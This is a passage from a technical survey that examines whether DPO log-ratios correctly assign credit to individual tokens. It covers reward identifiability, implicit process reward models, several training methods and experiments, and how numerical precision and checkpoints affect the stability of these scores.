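Cao and colleagues show that the reward can be recovered in some other settings. Two agents with the same reward identify it up to a constant if their discount rates or transition rules differ enough. A reward that does not depend on time can sometimes be recovered from a single agent, but only if the agent can reach every state after some common number of steps. Neither result applies to text generation, which has a single transition rule and usually no discount, and in which a given prefix can occur at only one length. Training at a second value of β would not help either, because shaping preserves the optimal policy at every β.

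Asking people different questions might help. According to Skalse and colleagues, noisy comparisons of arbitrary fragments, including a single step against no step, would determine the reward of every possible step. But this requires people to judge only the reward collected within the fragment. Someone shown half a proof is more likely to judge whether it will lead to a correct result, which is a judgement of value.

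Of all the per-token rewards that imply the same preferences, only the log-ratio has a soft value of zero in every state. This makes it a canonical way to split the reward among tokens. It correctly measures how much each token changes the best achievable outcome, but it is not evidence of where the reward was earned. For example, if readers dislike a summary only because its last sentence is false, the log-ratios may be most negative several words earlier, at the token that made the false sentence likely.

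### Responses that nobody compared

So far we have assumed that the total reward of every response is known up to a constant. A real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the DPO loss depends only on the summed log-ratios of the responses in the dataset. Suppose the only comparison in the example is between aa and bb, and 80 per cent of people prefer aa. A policy fits this preference perfectly if its summed log-ratio for aa exceeds that for bb by log 4 = 1.386. The table shows three such policies.

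| | All credit on first token | All credit on second token | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a as first token | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Probability of a after a | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Probability of b after b | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Log-ratios of aa | 0.470, 0 | 0, 0.470 | 0.356, 0.184 |
| Log-ratios of bb | −0.916, 0 | 0, −0.916 | −0.558, −0.289 |
| Predicted share preferring aa to bb | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
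| Predicted share preferring ab to ba | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The first two policies agree on the total log-ratio of each compared response, but one gives all the credit to the first token and the other to the second. Unlike two shaped versions of one reward, they make different predictions about finished responses. Asking people to compare ab with ba would show which policy is closer to the truth. This is easy with two-token responses, but most such comparisons will never be made for responses of realistic length.

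Gradient descent in small steps from the reference model produces the third policy when each state has its own adjustable logits. This policy puts about two-thirds of the margin on the first token. Raising the probability of a at the prompt lowers that of b, so the updates from aa and bb shift the first choice in the same direction, but after the first token each response affects a different state. The split therefore reflects where the two responses diverge and is not evidence of what people liked.

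A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update on aa and bb also changes its predictions for ab, for ba and for other prompts. How the network generalises therefore determines which of the many policies that fit the data training produces. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares how two kinds of reward model generalise when trained with the same data, loss and initial language models. One computes the reward from log-ratios, the other from a linear layer on top of the network's internal representation of the response. The log-ratio models were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to a reliance on superficial features of the tokens. In a log-ratio model, raising the reward of one response may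 leave unchanged, or even lower, the reward of another with the same meaning but different words. They tested the ranking of whole responses, which is easier to get right than the split of reward among tokens because errors on individual tokens can cancel in the sum.

The value of a prefix depends directly on this generalisation. In the first policy of the table, the token a has a log-ratio of 0.470 at the prompt because ab is as good as aa under that policy. In the second, it has a log-ratio of 0 because ab is poor enough to offset aa. The two policies give the first token different values because they give different values to ab, which nobody read. Nobody has read almost any of the continuations of a prefix early in a long response either.

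One remedy is to add assumptions. *TokenRatio*, which also trains on comparisons of whole responses, assumes that a Bradley–Terry model governs preferences between next tokens after the same prefix, and derives a loss from that. Such an assumption can select one policy from the many that fit, and it may be reasonable, but the comparisons provide little evidence of whether it is true. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point more generally. They note that a judgment of a whole response does not determine how credit is divided among its tokens, so that division has to come from further data or prior knowledge.

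### Who writes the rest of the response

A soft Q-value assumes that an optimal policy under the KL penalty generates the rest of the response, while ordinary credit assignment assumes that the current policy does. Suppose the current policy is the reference model and there are two ways to open an answer. After the first opening, the model always reaches a reward of 0.6. After the second, it reaches 0.9 30% of the time and 0 otherwise. The average rewards are 0.6 and 0.27, so the first opening is better under the current policy. But at β = 0.1, the soft Q-values are 0.60 and 0.78, so the second is better, because an optimal policy would nearly always choose the continuation worth 0.9, with a KL penalty of about 0.12. A developer should therefore prefer the first opening if they are about to deploy the current model and the second if they are about to train it further.

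Log-ratios can rank responses well even when the model almost never generates a correct one. Razin and colleagues trained a model with about 1 billion parameters to prefer Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, over routes that do not. On new networks, its log-ratios ranked the correct route higher in 99.3 per cent of pairs, but the model generated no correct routes. This is possible because, as they prove, log-ratios can separate all correct from all incorrect responses by a margin δ while the total probability of a correct response grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model succeeds once in a trillion attempts, the trained model may still succeed only about twice in a hundred million.

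Nguyen and colleagues give an exact condition under which a token score d can stand in for the action value of the current policy π:

d(s, v) = ω₀(s) + ω₁(s) · Q^π(s, v), with ω₁(s) > 0

Here v is a candidate token in state s, and Q^π(s, v) is the average final reward if the model writes v and then continues under π. The offset ω₀ and the scale ω₁ may depend on the state but not on the token. The condition holds exactly when every small shift of probability among the tokens in a state changes the average score in proportion to the change in average final reward.

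Training on scores that rank the tokens correctly can still produce changes that don't increase the expected reward. In their example, three tokens have action values 0, 1 and 2 and scores 0, 1 and 4. Moving some probability from the middle token equally to the other two leaves the expected reward unchanged, because the average of 0 and 2 is 1, but raises the expected score, because the average of 0 and 4 is 2. This problem cannot arise with only two tokens, since any scores in the right order satisfy the condition.

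Soft-optimal log-ratios satisfy the condition for soft Q-values, with an offset of −V(s) and a scale of 1, but they generally don't satisfy it for ordinary action values. When the reward is right-or-wrong and β is small, they measure proportional improvement. If three candidate tokens lead to success rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, their log-ratios are evenly spaced but their action values are not. This mismatch shrinks as β grows. Even a score that satisfies the condition may have a different scale in each state, so it may not support the comparisons between tokens at different positions that are needed to divide credit over a whole response.

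One kind of log-ratio does have a direct connection to the current policy's chances. For a reward of 1 or 0, let q₁(v|s) be the probability of token v among the continuations from s that eventually succeed, and q₀(v|s) its probability among those that fail. Bayes' rule gives

log( q₁(v|s) / q₀(v|s) ) = logit P(success | s, v) − logit P(success | s)

where logit p = log( p/(1 − p) ) is the log-odds of success. In the multiplication example, the model wrote "68" with probability 0.7 and then succeeded nine times in ten, and its overall chance of success was 0.66. Among successes, "68" has probability 0.63/0.66 = 0.955, and among failures 0.07/0.34 = 0.206. The logarithm of their ratio is 1.53, which is also the rise in log-odds from 0.66 to 0.9.

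The identity, which Nguyen and colleagues take from earlier work on credit assignment in hindsight, ranks tokens correctly but does not generally give the affine relation, because log-odds are a nonlinear function of probability. It requires that success and failure are both possible, that the policy π generates the tokens both before and after v, and that q₁ and q₀ come from the same process. Prompting a model with a helpful hint and then with a misleading one yields a ratio of the same form but doesn't guarantee these conditions. When Nguyen and colleagues tested scores from privileged hints or answers, the scores tracked success on biology questions but not on competition mathematics.

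A DPO log-ratio divides by the token's probability under the reference model, whereas the identity divides by its probability among failures. At the optimum, for a right-or-wrong reward and small β, the DPO log-ratio is β times the change a token makes in the log of the reference model's success rate. For "68", that change is log(0.9/0.66) = 0.31. The optimal log-ratio therefore ranks tokens by the reference model's chance of success, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the trained model's chance of success or to graded rewards such as those of the two openings.

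### What a fixed convention can supply

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) reply to the objection from shaping in *Se-DPO*. Their method reweights each token in the DPO loss according to the size of its log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. They accept that shaping allows other splits, but they argue that the log-ratio split is canonical, that anyone with the same two models can reproduce it, and that it gives a practical training signal. This reply is right about soft advantages, and they could have claimed more, because soft advantages are the same under every shaping.

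The evidence that the method is useful is mixed. For one 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of chat responses, from 40.8 per cent with DPO to 50.6 per cent. The same model's score on MT-Bench, another chat test, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Even a better chat model would not show that the token values were correct, because reweighting can help training for other reasons.

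If tokens are weighted unequally, the sum of their log-ratios also no longer tracks the total reward, because the soft values of intermediate states don't cancel. For example, with the original four rewards, weighting the first token's optimal log-ratio by 1.5 and the second's by 0.5 gives sums of −0.43 for ab and −0.36 for ba. These are nearly equal, although the rewards are 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the leftover terms and call their loss an approximation.

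For a pessimistic bound, a convention helps by fixing the quantity to estimate as the log-ratio that would be optimal for people's actual reward, given β and a reference model. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards that an agent's behaviour only partly identifies. It uses a least-squares rule to select one of the possible rewards and proves high-probability, finite-sample error bounds for that reward.

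The convention doesn't supply a margin of error. Recomputing a log-ratio from the same two models gives the same number, however wrong the trained model is. When the only comparison is between aa and bb, one policy that fits the data perfectly gives the first token a a log-ratio of 0.470, and another gives it 0. A third policy assigns probability 0.05 to a as the first token, 0.95 to a after a, and 0.0125 to b after b. It also predicts that 80 per cent prefer aa to bb, but its log-ratio for the first a is −2.30, because it implies a much higher reward for ba, which nobody compared, than for the other responses. Raising the reward of ba further lowers that log-ratio without limit. A finite lower bound therefore needs an assumption about the responses nobody compared, such as a cap on their reward or a limit on how much it can differ between similar responses, and the bound holds only if that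 assumption is true.

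## Whether log-ratios credit the right tokens

Comparisons of whole responses don't determine how credit is split among tokens. The split depends on how a network generalises, so only experiments can show whether trained models credit the right tokens. Some researchers have inspected the log-ratios of individual tokens or steps. Others have used log-ratios to train another model and measured its performance.

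### False details in Reddit summaries

The earliest evidence comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who in 2024 used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had named a salary range of 38,000 to 45,000 at a job interview, been offered 38,000, and wondered whether to negotiate. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of the post and made a copy with two errors, changing the offer to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. They then computed the log-ratio of every token in both versions. The log-ratios of the erroneous tokens stood out, while those of the other tokens barely changed.

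The model had learned only from judgments of whole summaries, so this is how successful credit assignment should look. The salary test is also well designed, because the two versions are identical up to the salary and the log-ratios therefore compare two tokens in the same state, as they are meant to. But the result is qualitative, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge. They showed coloured text for a few chosen examples and did not report a success rate over many summaries. The errors were also blatant, and noticing a number that contradicts the post is easier than identifying which of several plausible words made a summary go wrong.

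Their other experiment used the log-ratio identity to guide a search. Summing the identity over the first tokens of a response, up to a state s, gives

Σ β log π\*(a|s) = Σ [ r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) ] + V(s) − V(prompt)

where the sums run over those tokens and the states in which the model chose them. Under an optimal policy, the most probable partial text is therefore the one with the best total of reward so far, reference log-probability and soft value of what may follow. Beam search looks for such texts by keeping the k most probable partial texts at each step and extending each of them.

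Beam search with five beams raised the DPO model's win rate against the summaries people had preferred by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 new posts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the fall as over-optimization. The initial gain fits the theory, but beam search can also improve the output of models with no preference training. The gain would be stronger evidence if the same search over the reference model produced a smaller one. Win rates also compare whole summaries, so they don't directly show whether the log-ratios credit the right tokens.

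### Reading step scores from right and wrong answers

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Training one usually requires a label for every step, from people or from sampling many continuations to see how often the step leads to a correct answer. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids step labels with an "implicit process reward model". It defines the reward r(y) of a solution y as the solution's log-ratio and trains the model so that r(y) is high for solutions with correct answers and low for the rest. The loss can be DPO, on pairs of right and wrong solutions, or cross-entropy, which treats σ(r(y)) as the predicted probability that a single solution is right. The score of a step is then the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

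To justify this, Yuan and colleagues prove that the log-ratios of a partial solution add up to its soft value under r, given by the exponential-average formula derived earlier. This value lies between the average and the maximum of r over the reference model's continuations, and they argue that it may therefore be more accurate than either. However, the formula holds for any two models, trained or not, and it averages the learned r rather than actual correctness, so the step scores are only as good as r is on continuations that training never included.

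The same formula limits the cross-entropy version. Suppose the reference model solves a problem nine times in ten. Over all its solutions, exp(r/β) must average 1, so over the correct ones it can average at most 1/0.9 = 1.11. With β = 0.05, the value that Yuan and colleagues used, r can average at most about 0.005 over correct solutions. The loss pushes the predicted probability σ(r) towards 1 for these solutions, but an r of 0.005 gives only 0.501. On easy problems, the model can therefore lower the scores of wrong solutions but can barely raise the average score of correct ones. DPO avoids this limit because it needs only the difference between the scores of two solutions to the same problem.

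Yuan and colleagues trained several log-ratio reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They had three models write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems, scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, and selected the solution with the highest score. On average, the selected answer was correct 50.4 per cent of the time with the DPO version and 48.4 per cent with the cross-entropy version. A conventional process reward model, trained on the same data with step labels from sampled continuations, reached 47.8 per cent and took about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version.

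These results show that log-ratios can select good solutions with few resources. They don't show that the low-scoring steps were the bad ones, and the log-ratio may have contributed less than the comparison suggests. Scoring solutions by the plain probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without further training or a reference model, gave 45.8 per cent. Leaving the reference model out of the trained model's scores made little or no difference.

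Yuan and colleagues also tested how well the trained models solve the problems themselves. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2 per cent of them before training and 25.8 per cent after DPO. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy for a reward of 1 for a right answer would solve nearly every problem that the reference model can solve at all. The trained model is optimal for its own implicit reward, so this reward must be high for many wrong answers. If the two accuracies hold for ordinary sampling, the trained model's wrong solutions must have positive log-ratios on average, because it writes wrong solutions more often than the reference model.

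### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model can find the earliest wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem, or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on fully correct solutions, so a model cannot do well by always reporting an error or never reporting one. The problems come from four sets, which range from school-level word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad questions.

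*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares two implicit models, both called EurusPRM, with models of similar size trained on step labels. All numbers in the table are percentages.

| Model | Source of training labels | Errors located, GSM8K | Correct solutions recognised, GSM8K | Average F1, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Implicit method | 46.9 | 42.0 | 31.2 |
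| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Implicit method | 51.2 | 44.0 | 31.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Success of sampled continuations | 32.4 | 91.7 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 53.1 | 95.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Sampled continuations, kept where a language-model judge agreed | 72.0 | 96.4 | 73.5 |

The implicit models score far below those trained on human or jointly checked step labels. But whether a step is wrong is a different question from whether it lowers the chance of success. In the earlier multiplication example, the model still reached the right answer one time in ten after writing "58", and some errors do no harm. Even a perfect estimate of value would therefore lose points on this test. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, which learned directly from the success of continuations, has almost the same average as the implicit models, so the averages alone do not show that log-ratios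 are poor estimates of value.

The implicit models wrongly reported an error in more than half of the correct GSM8K solutions, compared with about a twelfth for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B. This is probably because a sound step barely changes the value of a solution that is already going well. The step's log-ratio should therefore be close to zero, so a small error in the score can push it below the threshold for reporting a mistake. Longer solutions give more chances for this to happen, and on the two olympiad-level sets the implicit models recognised only 18 to 25 per cent of the correct solutions. A better threshold might help, but a token-level bound would also have to distinguish small negative values from noise.

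In the same comparison, both EurusPRM models gave their lowest step score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40 per cent of solutions. A model can do this by recognising a wrong answer without detecting the step that caused it. On solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, the EurusPRM models found the error 23.5 and 27.4 per cent of the time, against 38.2 per cent for the model trained on human labels. Training on outcomes does little to teach a model to penalise these errors, because the final answer is correct.

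Later step-checkers still score well above the implicit models. *GPRM* (2026) lists R-PRM-7B at 65.2 after supervised training and 70.4 after DPO. R-PRM writes an analysis of each step before judging it, so this gain shows that DPO can improve a written judgment, but it isn't evidence for or against using log-ratios as scores.

### Log-ratios as rewards during training

If log-ratios assign credit well, a model that learns from them should improve faster than one that learns only from final answers. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* with a method called PRIME. It starts with three copies of one language model as the policy, the scorer and the fixed reference. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker marks the answers. The scorer trains on these marks, and the policy receives the log-ratios between scorer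 and reference as token rewards, in addition to the checker's mark. The scorer keeps learning because a fixed scorer loses accuracy as the policy changes.

A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 28.8 per cent on seven tests of mathematics and programming. Training it for 240 steps on the checker's marks alone raised the average to 36.9 per cent, while training it with PRIME raised the average to 41.0 per cent. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40 per cent of the steps, although each step took 680 seconds instead of 531.

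This is a real improvement, but one of their own comparisons shows that the token-level split may have had little to do with it. Let R be the checker's mark, r(y) the log-ratio of the whole solution, and v the sum of the log-ratios before the current token. Cui and colleagues tried two ways of using the scorer in REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that changes each token's probability in proportion to a weight:

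- With the log-ratios as a value estimate, the weight is R − v.
- With the log-ratios as rewards, the weight is R plus all log-ratios from the current token onwards, which equals R + r(y) − v.

The version with rewards did much better. The two weights differ only by r(y), which is the same for every token in the solution. Because v depends only on tokens already written, subtracting it does not change the average update, although it can make individual updates more or less noisy. With no discounting and before any clipping, the better version therefore trains the policy, on average, to maximise R + r(y), a reward for the whole solution. The split among tokens can help only by reducing noise.

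The weaker version also directly tests whether the running sum of log-ratios works as a value estimate. Subtracting an accurate estimate of the policy's expected reward makes updates less noisy, which should speed up learning. Subtracting the running sum did not help enough to be competitive. This is evidence against treating the sum as the current policy's value, though a soft value differs from expected reward even in theory, and the scorer's numbers may not be on the same scale as the checker's marks.

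### Separating the scorer from the writer

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, argue that a model that generates text is badly suited to scoring it. When training is imperfect, the model may assign high probability to an error, and dividing by the reference model's probability can produce extreme scores. In their main example, a word problem about money, a DPO model gave large log-ratios to line breaks in both the right and the wrong solution, but not to the amounts that determined the answer.

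The first objection is weaker for log-ratios than for plain probabilities, because a token that both models find likely has a log-ratio near zero. The scores on line breaks are a more serious problem, but they might reflect the training data. Chen and colleagues drew their solutions from nine models of very different strength. If the stronger models laid out their solutions differently, line breaks would have predicted correct answers, and a model trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions could have learned this. The scores would then be reasonable predictions in that dataset, even though adding a line break to a bad solution would not make the solution better.

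Their alternative, Q-RM, is a separate model that never writes text. It outputs a score Z(s, a) for token a in state s, and training fits the probability that a preferred response beats a rejected one as

σ( β [ mean of Z over the preferred response − mean of Z over the rejected one ] − γ )

with β = 0.2 and γ = 2. Chen and colleagues derive this from the soft-value equations by treating Z as the logits of an optimal policy. They assume that this policy is almost certain of each next token, so its log-probabilities are close to Z minus the largest logit in the state. They then replace the largest logits, which vary from state to state, with the single constant γ. This is the free offset of the logits again, and fixing it by hand means that Z is a Q-function only approximately.

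Each scorer was built with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and used to train a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over GSM8K and the harder MATH. Before this training, the average was 45.3 per cent. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

| Scorer | Trained with PPO | Trained with REINFORCE |
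|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole solution | 46.7 | 48.6 |
| DPO log-ratios | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Q-RM | 52.6 | 53.3 |

Q-RM beats log-ratios by 4.6 and 5.7 points. Log-ratios beat a single score for the whole solution with PPO but not with REINFORCE, so they have no clear advantage here. The ranking does not fully hold on other tasks. With PPO on AlpacaEval 2, another token-level scorer beat Q-RM by 28.9 to 27.2 per cent.

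The DPO log-ratios and the whole-solution scorer both distinguished right solutions from wrong ones better than Q-RM did, although the models trained with them did worse. This suggests that accuracy on whole responses is a poor guide to how useful token scores are. But the experiment changes more than the scores. With PPO, Q-RM's output serves directly as a Q-value, while the other scorers' outputs pass through a standard procedure that combines rewards over later tokens. Chen and colleagues also measured the final models, not the accuracy of the scores on tokens whose effect was known.

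### Whether a better model shows correct credit

Log-ratios can also improve DPO. *TGDPO* (2025) trains an ordinary DPO model, then trains again with a different weight for each token. If a token's log-ratio under the first model is d, its weight is 1 + αd in the preferred response and 1 − αd in the rejected one. With α = 0.5, a token with a log-ratio of 0.4 has a weight of 1.2 in a preferred response and 0.8 in a rejected one. The second round therefore gives more weight to apparently good tokens in preferred responses and apparently bad tokens in rejected ones.

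Across four combinations of model and data, win rates were higher than the best competing method's by up to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, 4.3 points on Arena-Hard (a set of difficult requests) and 7.5 points on MT-Bench. In one combination, the MT-Bench win rate was 45.0 per cent, below DPO's 46.3 per cent.

Pure noise would probably not produce a consistent gain, so the result is some evidence that the log-ratios contain useful information. But the gain depended surprisingly little on how good the first model was. Weights from a DPO model with a win rate of 34.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 led to a final win rate of 42.8 per cent. In the main experiment, ordinary DPO reached 41.7 per cent and the final model reached 43.9 per cent. Either the weaker model assigned credit nearly as well, or the method doesn't need very good credit assignment.

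Another possible explanation is that the weights make training more stable. When training continued until the loss stopped falling, ordinary DPO dropped from 41.7 to 30.7 per cent, while the weighted method stayed at 43.9. Changing α from 0.5 to 2 also had little effect. A control that shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response would separate the two explanations. If shuffled weights worked equally well, it would not matter which tokens received the credit.

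The derivation doesn't settle the question either. As in Se-DPO, unequal weights leave some soft values of intermediate states uncancelled, and the method drops these terms. *TGDPO* justifies this by proving that, for any one pair of responses, the dropped terms do not change which policy fits better. But across a dataset, these terms vary between pairs and change how much each pair counts, so dropping them can change which policy minimises the loss.

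### Ratios produced by hints

Nguyen and colleagues tested the broader practice of treating a change in likelihood as a measure of value. They compared probabilities from one model given different hints or none, not from a reference model and its KL-optimal policy, so their results apply only indirectly to DPO log-ratios.

The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2025, a difficult school competition. For each solution, another language model wrote one helpful hint and one plausible but misleading hint. A token's score was its log-probability with the helpful hint minus its log-probability with the misleading one. They subtracted the average score over possible next tokens from each token's score, limited extreme values, and averaged the results over the solution.

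The AUC measures how well the averages separated right solutions from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The averages had an AUC of 0.505, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.483 to 0.524, and 0.474 after adjusting for length. The hints contained useful information that the likelihoods did not reflect: a language model given the same material picked the better of two solutions in 51 of 54 valid judgments.

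The hints also differed in wording. The helpful ones hid some numbers and often included formatting instructions, while the misleading ones stated wrong values explicitly, so the score may have partly measured style. A hint written after reading a solution can also favour that solution just by describing it. When Nguyen and colleagues instead used hints written for other solutions to the same problem, the AUC was 0.512 with one type of hint and 0.416 with another, which is close to or below the 0.5 expected by chance.

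A simpler score, which compares the probability with a helpful hint to the probability without any hint, was negative on average for both right and wrong solutions. In two sets of solutions, more than 99 per cent of the correct ones had a negative total. For solutions written without the hint, the average total over the correct ones is

log( chance of success with the hint / chance without it ) − KL

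where KL measures how differently the model writes correct solutions with and without the hint. If a hint doubles the chance of success, the first term is 0.69. If the KL term is 5, the average is still −4.31. A KL-optimal policy for a right-or-wrong reward behaves differently. It raises the probability of all correct solutions by the same factor, so the KL term is zero and every correct solution has a positive log-ratio. Hints provide no such guarantee.

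After 49 updates, a model trained only on whether its answers were right averaged 64.2 per cent on AIME 2025, while five models trained with the token scores added in different ways averaged between 24.2 and 33.9 per cent. All five confidence intervals for the difference excluded zero. Missing answers do not explain the gap, because the models trained with token scores completed their answers in the required format more often than the model trained without them. In a separate analysis, 57 to 71 per cent of the total magnitude of the token scores fell on the tenth of tokens where the model's prediction was least certain. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a token important, since the next token can also be uncertain when two phrasings are equally good. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Harne and colleagues, who found that much of the training signal from hints falls on punctuation and common words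 such as "the".

The same approach looked much better on biology questions, where Qwen3-8B, another open model, received the correct answer as its hint. Its scores separated right from wrong responses with an AUC of 0.924 when the model answered without a reasoning phase and 0.813 with one. Over 100 training steps, accuracy on 50 new questions rose from 31.5 to 58.3 per cent without reasoning and from 26.3 to 54.3 per cent with it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that checking the AUC is a practical way to screen token scores before training on them.

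The contrast supports this advice, but it comes from only two systems, which differ in model, subject, hint and training method. The biology gains are measured relative to the untrained model, with no comparison to training on right and wrong answers alone, so they don't show that token scores were better than an outcome reward. A model that has been told the answer will also raise the probability of the tokens that state it, so a high AUC could come largely from those tokens even if the scores don't identify which reasoning steps were useful.

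Token scores can rank tokens correctly even if their average cannot separate right solutions from wrong ones, though Nguyen and colleagues also argue otherwise. Suppose a solution starts with a 0.6 chance of success, a good token raises it to 0.7, and a fatal error lowers it to 0. The true advantages are +0.1 and −0.7. Scores of +1.0 and −0.7 have the right signs and could rank the alternatives correctly at both positions, but they add up to +0.3 for a failed solution. The AIME result rules out accurate advantages on a common scale but leaves open whether the scores rank tokens correctly within each state.

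### Measuring value by repeated continuation

A decisive test would compare log-ratios with independently measured success rates. The reference model, not the trained one, would continue a solution many times from just before a given token and many times from just after it. If p is the share of correct answers from before the token and p′ the share from after it, the optimal log-ratio for a right-or-wrong reward and small β should be close to β log( p′ / p ), as derived earlier. A trained model may have learned rewards on another scale, so the comparison should start with whether the log-ratios and the measured changes rank tokens in the same order, and only then move to whether their sizes agree.

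In the multiplication example, the token "68" raises the log of the success rate by 0.31. With eight continuations from each point, the number used for step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the standard error of this difference is about 0.28, nearly as large as the effect. With 100, it is about 0.08, but testing every position in a 500-token solution would then take about 50,000 continuations, so a realistic experiment would sample positions. It should include tokens with large, small and negative log-ratios, and some chosen at random, because testing only the most striking tokens would repeat the weakness of the Reddit examples. It should also try alternative tokens after the same prefix.

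Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison between their log-ratio scores and a model trained on the success of continuations. But they judged the two only by the solutions each selected, and two scorers can select equally good solutions while disagreeing about most prefixes. They also found that an untrained model's probabilities already select well, which suggests that the comparison needs the reference model's plain token probabilities as a control. If those probabilities predict the measured changes as accurately as the log-ratios do, preference training has not improved the credit assigned to tokens.

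## How stable token log-ratios are

Sampling continuations around a token tests the log-ratios of only one trained model. If the developer trained the model again, or computed its probabilities with different software, the same text would get somewhat different log-ratios. A bound on a token's value only has to cover the differences caused by changes that leave the true value the same.

### What can change

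The true value, as defined earlier, is the log-ratio that would be optimal for people's actual reward, given β and a reference model.

| What changes | Does the true value change? | What a bound should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of comparisons | No | Cover it |
| Random seed | No | Cover it |
| Checkpoint (a saved stage of training) | No | Fix the checkpoint in advance and allow for unfinished training |
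| Numerical precision | No | Add a small measured margin |
| Wording, with the same meaning | Not if people like both wordings equally | Allow for it separately |
| Reference model | Yes | Name the reference model |
| β | Yes | State β |

A 95 per cent lower bound should lie below the true value in at least 95 per cent of repetitions, where each repetition collects new comparisons and trains a new model. The bound must therefore account for variation from both the sample of comparisons and the training seed. Errors that every run shares, such as a consistently low score for one of two equivalent phrases, need a separate allowance.

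### Numerical precision

Computers round numbers, so the order in which software adds them affects the last digits. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists several reasons why the same weights give different logits in training and serving software: the two programs add terms in different orders, store intermediate results at different precision and round at different points.

These differences are usually small. For Qwen3-4B, *Relax* (2026) reports an absolute log-probability difference of 0.0122 with bf16, a common 16-bit number format, and 0.0016 with fp16, which keeps three more binary digits. At β = 0.1, the larger difference changes a log-ratio by 0.0012. By comparison, the token "68" in the multiplication example, which raised the chance of success from 0.66 to 0.9, has an optimal log-ratio of 0.031 at that β. The differences accumulate over a whole response. *Defeating the Training-Inference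 Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the mismatch grew with length in bf16 and was about 24 times smaller in fp16.

Unlikely tokens are the most exposed. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the mismatch as a shift ε in a token's log-odds. If one program gives the token probability p and the other gives it q, then

p/q = p + (1 − p) exp(ε)

With ε = 0.1, the two log-probabilities differ by 0.001 when p = 0.99 and by 0.099 when p = 0.01. Errors in a text are often unlikely tokens, so rounding can change log-probabilities most at the tokens where a reader most wants accurate values.

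Two copies of the same model can differ much more. In reinforcement learning, training software typically updates a precise 32-bit copy of the weights and generates text with a bf16 copy. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values is about 1/128 of the weight's size, so rounding discards any change smaller than half that gap. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that only 0.4–0.5 per cent of the rounded weights of Qwen3-1.7B changed at each training step, and that the rounded copy lagged 50 to 150 training steps behind the 32-bit copy.

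The mean absolute difference in log-probability between the two copies grew to 0.10–0.16 per token on mathematics and about 0.45 on logic puzzles. The mismatch that training software normally checks stayed near 0.01, because both sides of that check use the rounded weights. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.45 changes a log-ratio by 0.045, which is more than the value of "68". The saved 32-bit copy could also score 12 to 50 points lower than the copy that generated the text.

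Gao and Gao didn't measure log-ratios against a reference model, and DPO may behave differently. As a precaution, a developer should score text with the exact weights that users will receive, and compute the trained and reference probabilities with the same software.

### Checkpoints

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 comparisons at β = 0.1. They saved 15 evenly spaced checkpoints and tracked the absolute size of the token log-ratios in 200 samples. The ranking of tokens by absolute log-ratio approached its final order gradually. The sets of highest-ranked tokens early and late in training overlapped by 56 per cent. If these sets are the top fifth of tokens, as in the paper's plots, the overlap expected by chance would be 20 per cent.

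A separate experiment tracked the weights that a small network in Se-DPO assigns to tokens. Early in training, their correlation with the final weights was 0.493, and the fifth of tokens with the highest weights overlapped with the final top fifth by 33.6 per cent. The small network was still learning during the run, so this lower overlap doesn't show that the log-ratios were less stable than the 56 per cent overlap suggests.

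Zhao and colleagues suggest that the high scores other researchers found on punctuation and line breaks reflect an early stage of training. They may be right, but the gradual settling is weak evidence for this, because checkpoints tend to resemble the last one more as they approach it, whether or not the model is settling on the right tokens.

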